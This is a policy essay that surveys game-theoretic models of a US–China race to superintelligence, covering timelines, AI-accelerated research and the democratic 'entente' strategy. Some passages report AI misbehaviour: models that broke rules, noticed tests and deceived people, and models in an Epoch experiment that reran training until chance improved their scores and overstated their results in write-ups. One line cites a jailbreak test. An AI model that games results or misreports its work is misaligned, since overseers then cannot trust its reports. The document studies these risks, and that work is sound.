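The value of losing the race does not appear in the formula. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory has a strong reason to race if China is racing, but no extra reason to break a pause that China is keeping. They do have more to lose if they trust China wrongly, so they have a reason to demand good evidence that it has paused.

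How much risk a leader will accept depends on how they compare doom with victory. Most people would say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might personally gain a great deal from building it quickly, and would accept a much higher chance of doom.

### Do the reasons for racing undermine the race?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons to expect a trust dilemma. Their argument starts from two premises used by supporters of a race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and put their own survival first.

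The race raises the risk of war. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have a reason to attack the project's data centres before it was finished. Better security would keep China from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but it may leave force as China's only way to stop the project.

Loss of control would also be worse, because a system that could defeat every army would be an extreme danger to its own makers. It would probably have to improve very quickly, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. Fast improvement leaves little time to check whether control methods that worked on weaker systems still work.

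A democracy might gain less than it hopes from winning the race, even if it keeps control of its superintelligence. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could use that advantage to stage a coup.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected the other to. (Their payoff table swaps two entries, which makes restraint the better choice even against a rival who races, but the text clearly says that it is not.) They also give an example of how restraint could fail. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build, even though it knows that this endangers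 humanity. An agreement would have to lower the chance that China builds.

This is a strong reply to people who want to race because they expect a decisive military advantage, but a weaker one to people who want the lead mainly for economic reasons. It also does not establish that the dangers outweigh the benefits of winning, because Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. A government could accept that rapid progress makes control harder, put the risk of losing it at 3 percent, and still decide that winning is worth the risk.

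### What changes when one country is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one of the two countries lead, whereas the models so far treat them as equals. Each country either pauses or races towards superintelligence. A country that races has a safety level of s = 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and C measures how bad a catastrophe is relative to that. W now stands for the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 a country gets nothing if the other wins safely. σ controls how much the outcome depends on luck.

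With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and no gap between the countries, the result depends on C. If C is below about 1.6, each country races whatever the other does, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Between these values is the world of Trust, in which each country does what it expects the other to do.

Their fourth world, Subversion, appears when one country is ahead. Take a gap of 0.2, large enough for the leader to win 88 percent of the time if both make the same choice. The leader can afford to be careful, because it still wins 62 percent of the time if it pauses while the follower races. The follower has the opposite incentive. Racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The formulas give these outcomes:

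| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Countries are equal | Leader is ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

In the Subversion world, the leader's caution lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 6 percent, from 15 percent when both race. But if C is above 3.6, the gap between leader and follower helps. The leader will pause in any case, and the follower knows this, so they no longer risk racing out of mistrust.

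This result is more favorable to supporters of an American lead than one might expect from a paper that argues for a moratorium, but it holds only if the leader is willing to pause and the follower fears catastrophe enough not to exploit the pause. We also can't tell which column describes the real world, because the gap has no unit. An American lead of four to nine months could correspond to a gap of 0.2 or 0.02.

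A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win (W = 0.7), the thresholds for equal countries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

### Can fear stop a race that has already begun?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, thinks that a shared catastrophe will not deter countries once they are racing. A government deciding whether to deploy AGI now or wait faces the risk of catastrophe either way, because its rival may deploy a dangerous system first. The risk therefore cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the prize. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which rational governments deploy AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also expects smaller disasters to have little effect as warnings, since the prize would still be there.

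The same cancellation occurs in RAND's tables. When China accelerates, the United States incurs c whatever it does, so c doesn't affect its choice. The disagreement is over whether a rival is already certain to race or whether an agreement could still change that. Talks between Washington and Beijing have produced little so far, but the two governments can observe each other and respond, so Tan's starting assumption seems too pessimistic.

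Tan also assumes that a second reckless project adds no danger to the first. If it did, a country might do better to hold back even against a rival who was racing. In the RAND example, with China already accelerating, the United States would do better to hold back if the danger added by its own acceleration lowered its payoff by more than 1.6.

Tan proposes sharing the prize and making developers liable for the harm they cause. Tan recognises that liability would have to work as a deterrent, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction. It would also be much easier to impose on a company than on a nuclear power.

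Fear may also fail to stop a race if existing AI systems would remain dangerous after development stopped, because a company that stops avoids only the additional risk of the next step. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) proves that in this case a severe risk cannot stop the race unless it is still growing, because companies already in great danger have little future left to protect.

There is more room for restraint when rivals can see each other's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. The risk depends on how far AI is ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the companies race, and when it is high, they advance at the same pace as safety research. In between, either pattern can last. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United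 States and China.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a company that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This does not really contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing a rival's strength can make an unrestrained race more dangerous. Rivals who want to slow down together need to know whether the other side is slowing down too.

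### What the models leave out

All the models of countries treat a state as one person with one set of aims. In reality, companies make most decisions about AI development, and governments only partly control those companies. Politicians also have their own interests. A president facing an election within four years might take credit for a fast advance and leave the danger to a successor.

RAND's model also assumes that both governments hold the same beliefs about the danger. Without this assumption, one sceptical government is enough to start a race, even if the other is frightened. Suppose that in the example above China believes c is 2, while the United States believes it is 1. The United States will accelerate whatever China does. If China understands this, it will accelerate too, because it prefers 4 to 2.4.

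Roussel and colleagues take some hope from signs that governments increasingly fear losing control, such as the Bletchley summit. But American policy has since moved the other way, so the trend has not been steady.

The game may also need more than two players. Computing is expensive enough that a contest between two countries is a fair approximation for now, but a survey in 2020 found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Rendall and colleagues point out that several people behind those projects dismissed safety concerns, and that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If the cost of building advanced AI fell far enough, a pact between the United States and China would have to deal with such projects.

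The strangest assumption in the model by Roussel and colleagues is that one country still builds superintelligence when both pause. It does so safely, so a mutual pause gives each of two equal countries an even chance of a safe win. In a real moratorium, nobody would build it. The lower threshold on C would stay at 1.6 if governments valued that outcome halfway between winning and losing, but would rise to about 5.7 if they valued it no more than losing safely. A real moratorium would therefore appeal most to governments that are fairly content with the present balance of power. Similarly, in RAND's model one country always gets AGI, and the baseline pace adds nothing to the danger.

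### How large is the danger, and does racing increase it?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of losing control. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for human extinction is often about 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers in one large survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. These surveys are weak evidence, because people who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its long-term effects. By the W/(W + |D|) formula, a 5 percent risk makes a mutual pause stable if doom is more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. At 15 percent, doom needs to be only about 5.7 times as bad.

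The behaviour of existing systems is more informative. Some have knowingly broken rules or noticed that they were being tested, and Rendall and colleagues cite several studies in which models deceived people. Such behaviour makes it more likely that developers would miss a serious problem, especially if they were in a hurry, although these findings do not yield a probability of doom.

There are good reasons to expect a race to increase the danger. According to Rendall and colleagues, it would leave less time for alignment work and draw money and researchers away from it. It would also make the United States and China less willing to cooperate on safety research, and encourage secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Supporters of dominance answer that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down when it mattered. That is possible, and both Armstrong's model and Roussel's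 allow for it, but a country has to race to get such a lead and may never feel that its lead is big enough.

There is less direct evidence. Several safety researchers resigned from leading laboratories in 2024, and Tan notes that they cited the pressure to release products. That pressure came mainly from commercial competition, which would continue even if the United States and China stopped competing.

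*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some experimental evidence. In its game, unsafe development earns more points in every round but builds up a risk of ruin. Two players can each expect 59 points if they always choose safety, or 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin if they never do, so both do better by choosing safety once the risk passes about 13 percent. Players who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, although a high risk discouraged it. The risk in this game falls only on the player who takes it. If Tan is right, a risk shared with rivals would discourage people less.

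Some AI executives say they would prefer to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics suspect that government intervention would mostly protect the leading companies' profits. Statements of support are also easy to make, since each company can keep racing until the others stop. But if the executives mean what they say, their companies are in a trust dilemma. The American government could solve it by imposing the same limits on all of them, but no authority could do that for the United States and China.

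## How timelines and takeoff speed change the choice

Two governments that agree about how dangerous advanced AI is may still choose different strategies because they expect it at different times. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Takeoff speed is how fast AI then goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The two are separate, though people often confuse them. AGI could arrive next year and improve slowly, or arrive in 2045 and become superintelligent within weeks. A one-shot game, in which each country picks its pace once, cannot represent this difference.

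### Four combinations

In the table, a short timeline means a few years and a fast takeoff means months or less. The leader is the country ahead today, and the negotiator is anyone trying to arrange a deal between the leader and the follower.

| | Leader | Follower | Negotiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, fast takeoff | Today's lead could decide everything, but leaves little time for safety work | Cannot catch up by building, so must steal, sabotage or bargain | Needs a crude limit at once, with whatever inspection already exists |
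| Short timeline, slow takeoff | Gets AGI first, but must keep improving it to stay ahead | Can copy the leader and catch up | Can start with a rough deal and improve it as AGI's effects become clear |
| Long timeline, fast takeoff | Must hold its lead for years, until the moment it matters | Has years to build its own chip industry | Has time to develop inspection, but must finish before takeoff starts |
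| Long timeline, slow takeoff | Gains more from wide adoption than from being first | Can compete on adoption | Can add rules gradually, as problems appear |

A long timeline with a fast takeoff may be the easiest combination to mishandle, though a short timeline with a fast takeoff is the most frightening. Years of ordinary progress would give politicians little reason to fund an inspection system, and by the time they had proof they needed one, it would be too late to build it.

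A slow takeoff is better for nearly everyone because developers would have time to learn from accidents before their systems became too powerful to correct, and whoever was behind would have less reason to panic about coming second.

### One forecast, opposite policies

If AGI arrives within a few years, American export controls will have their full effect, because China cannot build chip factories in time to replace the chips it cannot buy. Some supporters of the entente strategy reason this way when they say that the window for a lead is closing in 2026.

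But safety researchers and diplomats would have no more time than chipmakers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that past arms control agreements with serious inspection took years to research and negotiate. So someone who expects AGI in two years might want more data centres or an immediate halt to development, depending on how much they fear losing control of the AI.

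Long timelines don't clearly favor cooperation or dominance either. Export controls give Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips, and they have more time to do it if timelines are long. An American government that expects its advantage to shrink should bargain now, while it has the most to offer, but a Chinese government with the same forecast should wait. Either government might also decide that it can safely leave talks to a successor.

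### Cooperation while AGI is still some way off

Abraham and colleagues extend their RAND model to a race that lasts many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. Both countries then collect an interim return from ordinary AI and play again. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and the game ends with the one-shot payoffs. The interim return is C for each country if both keep to the baseline pace, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country must stick to its chosen pace until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when

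((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

The term (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c on the left is what accelerating gains a country when AGI arrives, a better chance of coming first minus the added danger. The term C − F on the right is what the country gains in each round of waiting by staying cautious. The fraction (1 − p)/p adjusts for the length of the wait by dividing by the expected number of rounds of interim returns before AGI. That number is one at p = 0.5 and nine at p = 0.9, so the fraction falls from 1 to 1/9.

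With the values from the earlier example (x = 0.3, A = 10, B = 2), accelerating is worth 1.6 before subtracting c, and the condition becomes:

| Cost of added danger | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | C must exceed F by more than 0.6 | C must exceed F by more than 0.07 |
| c = 2 | F can exceed C by nearly 0.4 | F can exceed C by nearly 0.04 |

When c = 1, a longer wait makes cooperation easier only if caution brings at least slightly higher payoffs than acceleration during the wait. If acceleration brings higher payoffs, no wait is long enough for cooperation.

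When c = 2, a longer wait can even destroy cooperation. Suppose acceleration earns an extra 0.1 per round, but a country that accelerates loses 0.4 when AGI arrives because the danger outweighs its better chance of winning. If p = 0.5, the country can expect to earn only 0.1 extra in total before then, so it stays cautious, but if p = 0.9, it can expect 0.9 extra, so it accelerates. Acceleration probably earns more at present, since the best models attract customers and investors, although a bad accident could change that.

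Countries that can react to each other can also cooperate by each staying cautious until the other accelerates, then accelerating permanently. Abraham and colleagues show that if the wait is long enough, this threat can sustain cooperation whenever the interim return from mutual caution is higher than the return from mutual acceleration. The threat may also help when acceleration has the higher return. If c = 1 and acceleration adds 0.1 to a country's return each round whatever the other country does, the threat makes caution stable at p = 0.5, where it would otherwise fail, but not at p = 0.9. The threat only works if each country can detect the other's cheating.

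The model does not include takeoff speed. A fast takeoff would probably increase both the advantage of coming first and the danger, so it could make cooperation easier or harder. In the model, the chance that AGI arrives is also the same in every round. If that chance rises as research advances, an agreement might hold for years and then collapse. For example, if c = 1 and caution yields 0.1 more per round, caution is stable at p = 0.9 but not at p = 0.5.

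A more serious problem is that acceleration in this model affects who gets AGI but not when. Mutual caution therefore adds no years for safety research, though gaining that time is one of the main reasons to propose it.

### Would a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She expects them to assume the worst, so she would rather they get through this period quickly. The example is the early Cold War, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and had crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

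Kreps also expects AGI itself to make crises less dangerous. A government could use it to simulate how a blockade might escalate, or how sanctions would affect its own economy. Rivals whose systems made similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other. Separate national and commercial simulators could use common testing methods, so rivals would not have to share one system.

Kreps defends a race that is open as well as fast. The argument depends on governments being able to follow each other's progress through published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs. Kreps admits that a country that opened up while its rival hid its own progress could put itself at a disadvantage.

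In the same volume, Brundage in effect replies that speed is itself the danger, because companies in a hurry cut corners. Around 2023 they sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers were getting days or weeks to test one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems escalate a conflict before people can step in.

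Cold War history fits Brundage's view better. Both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s, yet the Cuban Missile Crisis came in 1962, so the dangerous period continued after both had the weapon. Brundage notes that the rivals needed years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction, and set up a hotline only after the crisis. AI, by contrast, could change the military balance within weeks or months.

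Racing also tends to destroy the openness that Kreps's argument needs. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let outside evaluators study how much AI was speeding up its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because the information might have helped other developers. A government with a military lead to protect would probably reveal less.

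Much of the disagreement comes from different timelines. Writing in 2025, Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so racing might remove a decade of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If that is right, racing could shorten the period of uncertainty only by months, while greatly reducing safety. James Fearon's doubts about AI superweapons do not depend on when AGI arrives, but he finds it plausible that short timelines would be more destabilising because governments would be more likely to panic.

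### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

A fast takeoff would most likely come from AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. Because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, the growth is more informative than the exact share.

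AI can do a large share of a project without speeding it up much. If Claude finished 26 percent of a project instantly and did not help with the rest, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast. The tasks that AI does badly limit the speed-up, so a fast takeoff requires AI to get good at nearly all of them. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the actual speed-up could be well above 1.35 times.

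METR's evaluators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. It takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

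Doubling the pace of AI progress makes a lead of the same number of months more valuable. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If the leaders now make a year's worth of progress in six months, the same delay leaves a follower twice as far behind in capability as before. The follower can also use AI to speed up its research, but it has less compute to run that AI on.

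A fast takeoff would require more than a constant doubling time. Each generation of AI would have to shorten the wait for the next. If the first generation took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, ten generations would arrive within two years. If each took 90 percent as long, ten would take about six and a half years. METR's estimate does not show which case is closer to the truth.

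*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could do a whole research project without help. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique, and compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, apparently by reusing older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

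Newer models that already knew the human method also failed to match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. This was one task, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, but the result is good evidence against the view that AI companies could already leave research to their models. The misleading write-ups are also a safety problem. A company that automated its research with such models would need people to check everything, which would slow it down, and a company in a race might skip the checks.

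Both results can be true, because a model can save researchers a lot of time without being able to replace them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. A whole project requires a long series of such choices, as well as noticing when an earlier one was wrong.

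### Planning without a reliable date

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because people define it differently, but narrower predictions are easier to check. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company would have an automated research intern by September 2026. Before that date, OpenAI's Noam Brown told a reporter he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. That suggests Altman was roughly right about an intern, although the same generation of models failed Epoch's test of independent research.

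For Brundage's prediction to come true, AI models would have to do almost every computer task better than people by the end of 2027. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that in October 2026 the best models averaged 65 percent on tasks from Epoch's own work. They would have to improve a lot, but recent progress has been fast enough that it would be unwise to rule this out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is less specific, describing AI that can design its own successor as not here yet and not inevitable, but possible sooner than most institutions are ready for.

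Governments and companies could tie limits to what AI can do instead of to a predicted date. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each company promise not to cross certain limits until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. One measure for setting these limits is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but warns that loss has drawbacks. It does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much better AI researcher.

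## The entente strategy: a coalition of democracies racing to a lead

Supporters of the entente strategy hope democracies can get far enough ahead in AI to slow down somewhat when development becomes dangerous and still build advanced AI first. This slowdown would not require a rival's consent.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei offers the strategy as a "current guess". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy (the carrot). Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated,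 until accepting the same bargain was better for them than continuing to compete. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a more military case four months earlier, in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to compress decades of weapons research into a few years, and he uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the advantage this could give. The American-led coalition, with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 soldiers and killed at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear power, a claim James Fearon would dispute.

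Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei expects a treaty to stop the race. Aschenbrenner worries about breakout, in which a party leaves an agreement or secretly breaks it and reaches a forbidden capability before others can respond. The arms control deals of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. Cheating on an AI treaty could bring a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months is enough. Amodei adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped, and that nobody has a way to make them stop.

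In May 2026 Anthropic turned these ideas into a policy programme, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. The case for the strategy has five premises:

- AI may let autocrats entrench themselves.
- The country that builds the best AI shapes the rules for it.
- Democracies can get a lead by controlling compute.
- A lead buys time for safety work.
- A rival that is clearly behind will accept better terms.

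### Autocracy and the rules for AI

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that AI could replace informers, censors and soldiers. It could read a whole country's messages, list everyone who disagrees with the government, and direct armed drones at anyone who protests. Aschenbrenner adds that a robotic army built to obey one leader would end coups.

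An American lead would not prevent most of this inside China. Chinese police could use models a year or two behind the best, which would probably be good enough to sort through messages. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. The lead would mainly protect other countries from conquest and cyberattack, and give democracies some influence over Beijing later. This aim is important but narrower than preventing AI autocracy.

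Anthropic supports the premise about rules by comparing safety practices. In 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. When CAISI tested models using a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8 percent.

These differences are large, but they reflect how carefully particular companies prepared particular models. A Chinese safety law could shrink them without any change in the political system, and the American government has recently been more eager to remove rules than to write them. Supporters can answer that American voters, courts and journalists can force a change of course, while nobody outside the Communist Party can do so in China. But Amodei himself ranks democracies second on his list of possible abusers of AI, because AI tools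 need so few people to operate them.

### From chips to a lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic estimated that the American lead over China in May 2026 was "at least several months" and thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible by 2028. With that lead, China would not match an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic wants the US government to act on chips, distillation and exports.

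Chips matter most, because a developer with fewer of them trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also cites an estimate that with tighter controls America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic expects such an advantage to compound, because a company that can run more experiments finds better methods sooner.

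Smuggling weakens the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, a practice Washington began to restrict only in November.

Distillation gives Chinese developers another way to keep up. They can send an American model millions of questions and train their own model on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

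By September, three American security agencies had named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy (NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). According to the agencies, the companies send requests through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that this kind of distillation is illegal, and AI companies to share what they know about suspicious accounts. But Chinese developers can also buy other people's conversations with American models, which is harder to stop than direct attacks, according to Martindale (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). Chip controls help a little here, since a company needs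 compute to train on the answers it collects.

Exports are meant to make the lead last. Sales of American chips and models abroad help pay for the next data centres and take customers away from Huawei and Alibaba. This goal conflicts with the other two, because Chinese companies might rent time in any foreign data centre or use any foreign customer's account to distil American models.

### Is such a lead realistic?

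A rough calculation suggests that a lead of 12 to 24 months is a plausible target. If progress depended only on compute, and the compute behind the best models grew fourfold each year, a country with 11 times as much compute as its rival would be about 21 months ahead.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the current American advantage over China in compute at about nine to one. By the same calculation, that should already give a lead of 19 months, but the actual lead is four to nine months. Anthropic would blame the difference on smuggling, overseas data centres and distillation, in which case closing the loopholes could add a year. If Chinese engineers are instead getting more out of each chip, enforcement will add much less.

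The size of the lead also depends on how each country divides its chips. If four American companies shared a ninefold advantage equally and China pooled all its chips, each American company would have only 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project. By the same calculation, that would give a lead of seven months. Chinese companies compete with each other too, so pooling does not explain the present gap, but Beijing could order them to combine.

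The upper end of Anthropic's range would require Chinese progress to slow drastically. A six-month American lead in mid-2026 would grow to 12 months by mid-2028 if China advanced at three quarters of the American pace. It would grow to 24 months only if China advanced at a quarter of that pace.

Anthropic would profit from all of these policies. Chinese companies sell cheaper alternatives to its models, distillation copies its product, and export promotion would bring it customers. An expert quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) says this commercial interest explains the company's position, though Global Times is a state-backed newspaper with an interest of its own. Anthropic's figures may still be right, but the company chose which estimates to cite, and its forecast deserves less weight than an independent one.

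### Do the controls make China self-reliant?

A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei customers and money to improve its chips. Anthropic replies that the Chinese government began its largest chip programmes years before the export controls and is still falling further behind. Amodei adds that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever America does, so selling it chips in the meantime would only help it.

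The controls may be speeding up China's chip industry and still leave it far behind in 2028, so both sides could be right about different years. Amodei thinks the controls can delay China by a few years at most, because it will eventually make its own chips. The strategy therefore depends on advanced AI arriving within those few years.

Aschenbrenner had less faith in chip controls. In 2024 he thought China had a reasonable chance of making adequate chips in large numbers within a few years. He also thought electricity would limit the biggest data centres more than chips would, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He therefore put more weight on security at AI companies, where a spy could pass on the key ideas behind a new model in an hour's conversation. The Huawei figures suggest he was too pessimistic about chip controls,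 at least so far, but they do not bear on his worry about theft.

### What a lead can buy

Amodei wants democracies to "spend" their lead on building AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner writes of "cashing in" part of the lead, for example by delaying six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to get better evidence that the systems are safe.

Suppose the coalition is 12 months ahead when it finds a problem that needs six months of extra safety work. It stops improving its models while China continues at its usual pace. When the coalition solves the problem, it is still six months ahead. If the problem needs two years of work instead, China catches up after one year. The coalition must then either go ahead with a system it knows to be unsafe or let China take the lead, perhaps with an unsafe system of its own.

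| Lead at the start | Lead after 6 months of safety work | Lead after 24 months of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | China 18 months ahead |
| 12 months | 6 months | China 12 months ahead |
| 24 months | 18 months | None |

The coalition may have time for somewhat more safety work than the table suggests. If a third of China's progress came from copying American models, a six-month halt by the coalition would bring China only four months closer, because there would be nothing new to copy. On the other hand, no government would willingly use up its whole lead when it has to guess how far behind its rival is. If it wanted to keep six months in reserve, a 12-month lead would leave only six months for safety work.

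Max Tegmark does not think any achievable lead would be enough. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he calls the entente a delusion because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He points out that nobody has published a quantitative plan for controlling AGI, although regulators demand numbers for much less dangerous machines. They require jet engines, for example, to fail less than once in a million hours.

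Tegmark would have each country ban AGI until its developers could offer guarantees of that kind. In the meantime, each country would move as fast as possible to develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals. He expects tool AI to provide most of the benefits, so he would accept waiting a couple of decades for AGI. He also expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as both did for drugs and aircraft.

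This is the most serious objection to the strategy, but its force depends on how long the safety problem will take to solve. Amodei regards misalignment as a real risk, but he doesn't think theory shows that it is inevitable or even probable, and he thinks the odds are good if people act carefully. On that view, six months could make a large difference. Tegmark thinks the problem could take decades. Nobody knows which of them is right, and the coalition might not find out until it had used up its lead.

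The analogy with drugs and aircraft is weaker. A country that sells unsafe aircraft gains no power over its neighbours, whereas a country that ignored a ban on AGI might. Some readers would also accept a real chance of losing control of AI to avoid an outcome they consider more likely. A commenter on Tegmark's essay suspects that Amodei puts the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acts to prevent it. That figure is a guess about Amodei's beliefs, but it would explain why he and Tegmark disagree so sharply about racing even though both fear AI.

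### Would anyone spend the lead?

Only American companies had frontier models until the end of 2025, yet they gave outside testers less and less time because they were racing each other. Several American companies share the lead over China, so one that pauses for six months will fall behind its American competitors before any Chinese company catches up. Amodei wants a common legal framework for all of them, but admits policymakers have largely rejected even simple measures.

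In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) called more insistently for a slowdown, partly because of how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. He also called for further measures against China, which he thought would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. The strategy's best-known supporter now wants to use the lead to slow down while also enlarging it. This is consistent if the measures slow China by more than caution slows the United States.

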